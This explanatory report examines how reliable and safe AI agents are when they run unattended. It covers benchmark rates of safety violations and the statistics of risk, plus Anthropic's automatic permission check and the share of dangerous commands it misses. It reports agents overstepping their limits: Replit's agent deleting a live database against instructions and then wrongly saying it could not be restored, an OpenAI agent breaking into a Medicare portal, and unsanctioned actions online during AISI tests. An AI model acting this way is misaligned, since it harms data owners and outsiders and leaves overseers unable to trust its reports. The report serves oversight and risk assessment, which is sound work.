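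15.7% of runs broke a safety requirement. This happened in 21% of the runs with a wrong result and about 10% of those with a correct one, so agents that get more work right should also tend to break fewer requirements. But almost a third of the runs that broke a safety requirement produced a correct result, so someone who checked only for correctness would have accepted them.

In the clinic task, for example, a private entry in the user's calendar helps the agent choose an appointment, but the agent must not mention that entry in its reply. The agent can pick the right time and still disclose the entry to the clinic.

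*OpenAgentSafety* (2025), a test of agents on workplace tasks, found that a large share of unsafe behaviour came from harmless-looking requests with an "easy but unsafe" solution. For example, an agent that lacks permission to open a file might give everyone access to it. The models behaved unsafely in 49% to 73% of the tasks that gave them an opportunity to do so. These figures are not comparable with the 15.7% in *ShellBench*, because the models were older and some of the simulated users had malicious aims.

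Two models that both fail about half the time can differ in how often they break safety requirements, so an employer can't identify the safer one by success rate alone. In *ShellBench*, Muse Wonder Full passed 47.4% of its runs and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 47.0%. Among the runs with correct results, Muse Wonder Full broke a safety requirement in 7.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 14.2%.

### How many of these violations would do damage?

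Although 15.7% of runs were counted as unsafe, far fewer would probably have done damage. In 711 runs the agent left no files, and these runs failed every requirement, including those on safety. They are closer to runs that stop with nothing done, and leaving them out lowers the share of unsafe runs to about 14.5%.

Many other violations are omissions. In one publicly released task, the agent must make sure that a child's school pickup is covered, and 79.5% of runs failed this requirement. An answer that doesn't mention the pickup fails, even though the agent has done nothing harmful. Koc and colleagues judge that an agent can fail six of the ten safety requirements broken most often in the public tasks just by leaving something out.

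Other violations could cost money. In a task about freight charges, 214 of 531 runs (40%) recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. The company would lose money only if someone, or another agent, acted on the recommendation. The average over all tasks was much lower, at 15.7%, so an employer can't assume that the average applies to its own work. Ten of the 362 safety requirements accounted for 39% of all recorded failures to meet a requirement.

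The AI judge that graded most of the tasks also made mistakes. Human annotators re-examined some of its verdicts on safety requirements and disagreed with 7 of 17 failures and 3 of 84 passes. Since 94% of all safety verdicts were passes, these rates imply that the judge wrongly failed about 2.5% of safety requirements and wrongly passed about 3.4%. The two kinds of error might roughly cancel out, but the samples are too small to be sure.

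*ShellBench* does not grade how serious a violation is. For τ-bench's customer-service tasks, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o check the records of their runs for broken rules and rate how serious they were. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Newer models broke the rules markedly less often, and most violations were low to moderate in severity.

*ShellBench* also gives some reason for optimism. The three models with the highest success rates broke a safety requirement in 9.4% to 12.2% of runs, compared with 24.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which passed only 21% of its runs. One exception was Gemini 4 Carbon, which had the fourth-highest success rate but broke a safety requirement in 20.6% of its runs, or 15.8% when runs that left no files are excluded.

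Some of the "low to moderate" violations in the Princeton study may be ones that a company would consider serious. The instructions to GPT-4o described a score of 6 to 8 out of 10 as high severity and gave the exposure of personal data as an example, but Rabanser and colleagues counted those scores as medium when they calculated their results.

The group calculates risk as the chance of a violation multiplied by its average severity, counting a low-severity violation as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. This is enough to compare models, but it understates differences in cost. If a low-severity violation is a $10 overcharge and a high-severity one exposes thousands of customers' records, the second can easily cost thousands of times as much, but its weight is only four times as large. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average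 can hide rare catastrophes. An agent that causes a catastrophe 1% of the time and otherwise behaves safely would still have a good average.

### A deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was trying out a programming agent from Replit. On the ninth day, he discovered that the agent had deleted a live database, although he had told it to change nothing without permission, Tom's Hardware reports. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin probably found the damage fairly quickly, because he had still seemed positive about the agent at the end of the eighth day.

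The agent then reported that restoring the data was impossible, but Lemkin recovered the database, according to his post reproduced by LatestLY. The lasting damage was much smaller than it first appeared, though the loss could have been permanent if he had relied on the agent's report. He also accused the agent of faking data, according to a news report collected in the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

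Developers routinely delete and rebuild databases while testing a program, but doing so was harmful here because the database was in use. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

### Non-public files on a Medicare portal

Damage can take much longer to discover when it affects someone outside the company that runs the agent. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and opened non-public files.

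Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access to the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency responsible for the portal | 83 |
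| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |

According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of "billions" of test and training runs. The Australian government's own systems had not detected it, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look into why.

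The known damage was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the Australian agency rated the impact as low. Even so, the government had to set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the public lost access to the portal. The delay might have been just as long if the files had contained patient records.

Checking the agent's answer would probably not have revealed the breach, because a summary of medical spending can be accurate and useful even if the agent had no right to open some of the files behind it. To find it, someone would have had to look at how the agent obtained its information.

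### Unsanctioned actions in a security test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced models can do, including in cyber security. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine evaluation of 122 runs. AISI found that agents in 10 of those runs had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

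The activity had begun on 25 July, so it went on for up to three days before anyone noticed. The attempts failed and did no known harm, according to the institute's technical paper, which the programmer Willison (2026) quotes. The staff noticed much sooner than OpenAI did in the Medicare case, partly because they were monitoring the data leaving their systems.

The 8% rate (ten runs out of 122) doesn't apply to ordinary office work, because the institute had set the agents a cyber-security challenge and disabled some of the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. It also gave them internet access on purpose and did not explicitly tell them what was off limits, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

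The Replit and Medicare cases can't be used to estimate a rate either, since they came to public attention because something went wrong. They show that serious violations can happen outside benchmarks. Weaker agents might break rules more often, but would be less able to get into a government portal. As agents improve, violations could therefore become rarer but more serious on average.

### Rare harms at large volume

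A company that runs agents on a large scale can expect even rare harms to happen regularly. If *n* is the number of runs per day, *h* is the share of runs that contain a harmful action, and *D* is the number of days before anyone notices, the expected number of harmful runs by then is:

$$E = n\,h\,D$$

If 1 run in 1,000 does harm, a company with 1,000 runs a day should expect one harmful run a day on average. About 37% of days will have none and about 26% will have two or more, assuming the runs are independent. If nobody notices for 54 days, as in the Medicare case, about 54 harmful runs will have happened by then.

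| Share of runs that do harm | 10 runs a day | 1,000 runs a day | 100,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | one every 10 days | 10 a day | 1,000 a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | one every 100 days | one a day | 100 a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | one every 27 years | one every 100 days | one a day |

For a given rate of harm, an agent's success rate doesn't change how many harmful runs it produces. If two agents each do harm in 1 run in 1,000, they produce the same number of harmful runs over the same number of runs, even if one gets 90% of its tasks right and the other gets half right.

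A small trial is unlikely to expose a problem this rare. If an agent does harm in 1 run in 1,000, a trial of 100 runs has a 90% chance of containing no harmful action. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, an employer would need about 3,000 runs without a harmful action, and the testers would have to recognise any that occurred. The trial runs would also have to resemble the later work, because agents may break rules much more often in some tasks, such as the one about freight charges, than in others.

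Harmful runs can also come in clusters. If a supplier changes its invoice format and an agent reads the wrong line as the amount due, it will pay the wrong amount on every invoice from that supplier. An average of one harmful run a day could then mean 365 wrong payments in one afternoon and none during the rest of the year. A cluster may be easier to notice than scattered mistakes, but much of the money could be gone before anyone reacts.

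Better models reduce *h*, but companies may increase *n* at the same time. If a new model does harm half as often and a company uses it for ten times as many runs, the number of harmful runs rises fivefold. The company also gets far more useful work for that harm, so the change may still be worthwhile. But customers or other outsiders who bear the damage without sharing the benefit face five times as much harm.

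People make costly mistakes too, and a clerk may well pay 1 invoice in 1,000 to the wrong account. A clerk who handles 50 invoices a day makes this mistake about once every 20 working days. An agent with the same error rate that handles 1,000 a day makes it about once a day. If the company reviews its payments at the end of each five-day week, it will find about one wrong payment by the clerk every four weeks and about five by the agent every week.

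## When is it safe to leave such an agent unattended?

A programmer starts an agent in the evening and checks its code the next morning before anyone uses it. If a shop lets an agent write and send replies to customers overnight, nobody checks them before they go out. People call both uses "autonomous", but they require very different success rates. When the agent fails half the time, the programmer loses only the time spent reading and discarding bad code, while the shop sends bad replies to half its customers.

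### How reliable must unchecked results be?

Suppose an employer uses every result without checking it. Let *V* be the value of a good result and *L* the loss from a bad one, both compared with having no result at all. At a success rate of *p*, the average gain per result is *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is positive only if:

$$p > \frac{L}{L+V}$$

| Loss from a bad result, compared with the value of a good one | Break-even success rate |
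|---|---|
| One tenth | 9% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times | 80% |
| 9 times | 90% |
| 19 times | 95% |
| 49 times | 98% |
| 999 times | 99.9% |

An agent that fails half the time is worth using unchecked only if a bad result does less harm than a good one does good. Suggesting product names meets this condition, because a bad idea wastes only a few seconds of reading. Kwa writes in his note for METR that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more, which fits work where a bad result does at least 49 times as much harm as a good one does good.

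The reader who commented under Marcus's post put the threshold for autonomous commercial use at 95% to 99.9%, depending on the field. Those thresholds make sense if the loss from a bad result is 19 to 999 times the value of a good one. The comment gives no data, and the numbers can't hold for all commercial work because the losses differ so much. Rabanser and colleagues hold that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own. This is right if the loss from a bad result is more than nine times the value of a good one, as it easily could be with changes to a customer's bank details, but it is too strict for sorting holiday photos.

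An agent above the break-even rate may still be worth checking. If a check costs *c* and catches every failure, skipping it is better only when the success rate *p* is greater than 1 − *c*/*L*. Suppose a success gains $200 (*V*), a failure loses $200 (*L*), and a check costs $40. At a 50% success rate, unchecked use gains nothing on average, while checking every result gains an average of $60 per task. With these figures, checking is better until the success rate reaches 80%.

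The loss is also easy to underestimate, because it is an average that includes rare disasters. If most bad results cost $10 but one in a thousand costs $50,000, the average is about $60. An employer who had seen only the ordinary mistakes would assume $10 and, for work worth $20 per good result, would calculate a break-even rate of 33% instead of 75%.

### Five conditions for an unattended run

When someone checks every result before using it, the success rate mainly determines whether a run is worth its cost, while safety depends on what the agent can do before the check. Suppose a good result is worth $400 and each run costs $100, including the check. At a 50% success rate, the average gain is $100 per run. If a harmful action costs $50,000, one in every 500 runs cancels the gain.

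Raising the success rate to 75% doubles the gain, so the employer could tolerate one harmful action in 250 runs. If a backup reduced the damage from $50,000 to $500, the employer could tolerate one in five runs, even at the 50% success rate. Limiting the damage can therefore matter far more than improving the agent. An agent that fails half the time can run unattended if five conditions hold.

An agent is safe to leave unattended only if someone can undo its actions. In practice, this means that the agent works on a copy of the files or database, and that the employer has tested restoring the original from a backup. Sending an e-mail or publishing a file fails this condition because people may read it before anyone can withdraw it.

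The software an agent works in must also limit its access, because an agent can ignore a written instruction, as Replit's did. In *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy*, a TechRadar opinion article, an executive of the invoicing-software company Basware writes that "instructions are not a control". Pan and colleagues recommend describing the agent's job as carefully as one would for a junior operator, but giving the agent only the authority of an untrusted service account, which is a login for a program. Limits on what the agent can read matter too, since an agent that can't change anything may still open private files.

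Leaving such an agent unattended is safe only if its failures can be detected before anyone uses the results. A test, a comparison with source data or a competent reader can reveal them, but the agent's own report is not enough.

The employer also needs to cap spending, because the cost of a run is hard to predict. Rabanser and colleagues found that computing use varied widely between runs of the same task, especially on open-ended questions. In their example, a data-analysis agent might make 3 tool calls on one run and 47 on an identical request. An agent that keeps retrying an impossible task overnight could cost more than a good result is worth, so the employer should limit the time and number of attempts as well as the money.

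Finally, someone must have time to check the results. A person who can check eight results a day can't start 40 runs overnight and expect to use them all the next morning.

### Can a program approve the agent's actions?

An agent that asks permission before every command can't get much done while its user is asleep. Anthropic has replaced many of these requests with an automatic check in Claude Code, its programming agent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the check looks at each action and blocks those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval, so an unattended run would wait until someone returned.

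To compare the check with human approval, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers blocked only six commands that the check let through, so using both would have stopped just under 90%. The testers also became less careful, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

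The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells the product. Still, the finding agrees with Anthropic's usage data, in which people approve 97% of permission requests. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to hundreds of small ones.

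Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and users may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

The automatic check still lets through about one dangerous command in nine. If an agent attempted such a command in 1 of every 100 runs, it would carry it out in about 1 of every 900. Anthropic advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. The employer also needs to keep backups and limit the agent's access, because the check will miss some harmful actions.

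### Four cases

An agent that fails half the time can do some part of each of the following jobs alone.

| Job | Can someone undo it? | How does a failure show? | What the agent can do unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code on a separate branch | Yes, by deleting the branch | In tests and the morning review | Everything up to adding the code to the product |
| Monitoring a long computation | There is nothing to undo if the agent only reads and raises alarms | A missed fault looks like a quiet night | Watch the computation alongside existing alarms |
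| Paying invoices | Often not | The supplier complains or an audit finds it | Prepare the payments |
| Filing a legal document | Not fully, because the court and the other side have it | The judge or the opponent finds it | Research and write a draft |

Changes made on a branch, a separate copy of a program's code, don't affect the product until someone merges them. According to Anthropic, the self-driving company Nuro has agents work overnight to improve test scores and return finished changes for review by morning. If half of the changes are bad, the reviewers discard or repair the bad ones.

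The branch protects only the code, however. An agent that holds the password to a live database can damage that database from any branch, and one with open internet access can publish the code. The company should give the agent test data and no passwords to live systems. If the company merges every change that passes the automated tests, no person checks the results any longer, and the number of bad changes that reach the product depends on the quality of the tests.

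**Monitoring a long computation.** Suppose a computation costs $1,000 an hour and breaks down one night in ten, wasting six hours on average before someone notices in the morning, for an expected loss of $600 a night. An agent that catches half of the breakdowns immediately saves $300 a night, minus the cost of false alarms, so even an unreliable agent is worth using if nobody would otherwise be watching.

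If the agent replaces a technician who catches 95% of breakdowns, however, the expected loss rises from $30 to $300 a night. Because a missed fault produces no alarm, the employer might not notice the decline for weeks. A simple program that sounds an alarm when the computation stops making progress would catch many of the faults the agent misses.

Agents at OpenAI do best at monitoring, where they succeed at 79% of tasks, but that figure doesn't measure the share of faults they catch. A monitoring agent should be able to raise an alarm, and perhaps pause a computation that can resume from a saved state, but not delete anything. In a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automatic check blocked the commands.

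Suppose an agent pays invoices, and a correct payment saves $10 of a clerk's time while a wrong one loses $1,000 on average. The break-even success rate is 99%. If the agent pays only small invoices, so that a mistake loses $50 on average, the break-even rate falls to 83%, which is still far above the agent's 50%.

The agent can prepare the payments overnight, though, by reading each invoice, matching it to an order and filling in the amount. A clerk can then release them, or a program can release those that match an order, a delivery and a bank account already on file. If the agent succeeds half the time and each bad payment loses $1,000, the program would have to stop at least 99% of the bad payments to break even. The Basware executive points out that an invoice agent that needs to read a supplier's record shouldn't necessarily be able to change the bank details in it.

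An agent preparing a legal filing can search for cases and write a draft unattended, and a program can check whether the cited cases exist. The lawyer still has to read those cases before filing, because a real case may not support the argument. Correcting an error after filing can't undo the damage to the client's case or the lawyer's reputation.

Lawyers also have a duty to check what they file. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court document certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted cases that ChatGPT had invented and then stood by them. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) says that how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. A higher success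 rate may shorten the review, but the lawyer remains responsible for what they sign.

### How many clean runs are enough?

An employer may want to supervise an agent less after it has worked for a while without doing harm. If each run has the same independent chance *ε* of a harmful event, the chance of *n* runs in a row without one is (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *ε* gives the highest rate that the clean runs leave plausible at 95% confidence:

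$$\varepsilon = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Runs without a harmful event | 95% upper bound on the harm rate | Expected harmful events in the next 1,000 runs at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 259 |
| 100 | 3% | 30 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) uses this calculation to criticise a rule that gives an agent more freedom after ten approved actions in a row, because ten actions without harm can't rule out a harm rate of one in four.

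The count is of harmful events, not failures. An agent that fails half the time would never complete 300 tasks in a row, but it could get through 300 runs without doing harm if it stops or produces a visibly bad result whenever it fails. The employer has to define harm in advance and check the record of each run for it, because an agent can break a rule and still produce a correct result.

The count is also misleading if the employer restarts it after every harmful event and ignores the earlier ones. An agent that does harm in 1% of runs has a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without harm. Over ten such trials, the chance that at least one is harmless rises to about 40%. An employer who sees one harmful event should count it and continue to about 473 runs in total before concluding that the rate is under 1%.

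Runs that resemble one another provide less evidence. Suppose the 300 runs are invoices from 30 suppliers, ten from each, and outcomes for the same supplier have a correlation of 0.5. A common statistical adjustment treats them as about 55 independent runs, which raises the upper bound from 1% to roughly 5.5%. The adjustment is crude when no harmful events have occurred, but 300 invoices in the same format can't show how the agent will handle a new format.

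A clean record under supervision may also be due to the supervisor. If a clerk stops every wrong payment the agent proposes, the company will see no losses, but it can't tell from this what the agent would have done alone. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* makes this point about rules that count only approved actions. The employer should record what the agent proposed before anyone corrected it, and count a dangerous proposal as a harmful event even if a person stopped it.

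The evidence applies only to the conditions of the trial. Pan and colleagues argue that a change to the model, instructions or tools can invalidate it, so the employer has to retest whatever the change affects. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) similarly warns that statistical certificates of an agent's risk depend on assumptions that audits do not test. At 20 runs a working day, 300 runs take three weeks, but 3,000 take about seven months, and the company may well have replaced the model by then.

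For the worst kinds of harm, no practical trial can show that the risk is small enough. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a trial would need three billion hours without a catastrophe to support such a rate. An employer who fears that an agent could wipe its only customer database should therefore remove the agent's permission to do so and keep a backup.

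### Audits and staged permission

Once an agent's results go out unchecked, the employer can still have someone inspect a random sample. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 results a week and a person checks 50 of them. If 10% of the results are bad, the sample will contain about five bad ones, with only a 0.5% chance of containing none. If 1% are bad, the chance of finding none is 61%. A weekly audit would quickly reveal an increase in common failures, but it could miss a rare harm for months.

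At 45 minutes each, 50 checks take 37.5 hours, or about one person's working week. The auditor could check all results above a certain value, but would still need to check a random sample of the rest to find out if they got worse.

An employer can also use a trial to decide which results to release without a check. In *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), experts judge the answers that each of several possible rules would release, such as a rule that releases only answers above a certain confidence score. The method then picks the rule that automates the most work while keeping the error rate among released answers below a chosen limit. There is still a small probability, also chosen in advance, that the error rate will exceed the limit, because the trial might contain unusually easy cases.

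Testing a rule on the same cases used to choose it would make it look too good. *READY or Not* (2026) avoids this by choosing a confidence threshold on one set of cases, freezing it, and testing it on 375 others in a clinical benchmark. It then calculates a 95% lower bound on the success rate among the accepted cases. If the rule accepted 100 cases, the bound would be 97% if all were right and about 90% if five were wrong.

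Employers can also extend an agent's permissions in stages, and the Basware executive describes three. At first the agent makes recommendations and a person decides. Then it acts within agreed limits while a person handles the exceptions. Eventually it works independently within limits that the company has tested. He adds that an agent should be able to lose authority as well as gain it, and that a person who has to approve hundreds of unexplained recommendations by lunchtime is not really reviewing them. His company sells such systems, but the stages fit the statistics well, because the employer can decide how many harmful events it could tolerate at each stage and calculate how many clean runs the agent needs to move up. A harmful event or a new model would move the agent back down.

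A simulation shows why these steps should be small. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) trained a simulated agent on the first 80% of cases in a log of business transactions and tested it on the rest. As the researchers allowed it to act under greater uncertainty, the average number of human interventions per case fell from 3.02 to 1.90, but the share of cases completed safely also fell, from 55.6% to 45.2%. That is a drop of about 9 percentage points for each intervention avoided.

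The effect was also uneven. At one setting, a few very common steps no longer required approval, and the share of cases the agent handled without calling anyone rose sharply. A small permission change can remove human attention from much of the work, so the employer should measure how many cases still reach a person after each change.

### How much people supervise agents now

Most agents still run alone only briefly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code works for a median of about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The longest one in a thousand of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic concludes that models could handle more independence than people give them. But it sells such agents, and these data can't show whether the longer stretches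 would have been safe unsupervised.

People give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. New users let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of stretches of work instead of 5%. They seem to watch the agent and step in rather than approve each step.

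This doesn't show that the agent can work unsupervised. In a sample of interruptions, 32% provided missing information or corrected the agent. If that share applied to the experienced users, nearly 3% of their stretches of work needed information or a correction that nobody would have supplied overnight. The agent also asks for help, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. During an unattended run, it should save these questions and stop rather than guess.

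Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, although the 73% is probably too high. Only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible. But if each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of 100-action runs would contain at least one irreversible action. Such actions probably cluster in certain jobs, though, such as writing to customers, so many runs would contain none and others several.

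Nearly half of these actions were in software engineering, where people can test and reverse changes relatively easily. Anthropic used Claude to classify them and could not always tell a real action from a test. The results also cover only one provider. They predate August 2026, when auto mode became the default, so people may now supervise their agents less.

Serious incidents in 2026 made AI companies more cautious with their own agents. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its safeguards, The Rundown AI reports. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run them, although this varies a lot with the work. By that estimate, monitoring a run that costs $25 in computing would add about $5, much less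 than the cost of an hour of a professional's time. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules and for companies to slow down voluntarily.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton propose stricter reliability requirements as agents become more independent. They suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from an isolated trial to real work. They warn that companies could improve the scores without fixing the underlying problems, or release an agent too early because it scored well. An employer would have to work out the minimum scores from the losses that errors cause in its own field, because the researchers don't specify them.

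### Human oversight in law

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that sort job applications or assess people's creditworthiness, and AI safety components in certain regulated products. Under Article 14, developers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and must stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

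These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Act's list of high-risk uses would normally cover an agent that screens job applicants, but it generally doesn't cover writing ordinary code, monitoring a computation, paying invoices or drafting a law firm's documents. An employer using an agent to screen applicants would need a supervisor with the time to check on the agent and the authority to stop it, but the Act doesn't generally require a person to approve every action.

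Singapore's financial regulator also has guidelines urging banks to apply controls in proportion to their risk exposure and how they use AI, according to *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion article by an executive of the database company MongoDB. He cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight accounted for 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. He would reserve human judgment for cases such as suspected fraud or a large transfer to a new recipient, and let agents assemble documents within narrow permissions.

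An employer may have to pay for an agent's mistakes whether or not it supervises the agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The loss *L* in the break-even formula should therefore include harm to customers and other outsiders as well as the employer's own costs.
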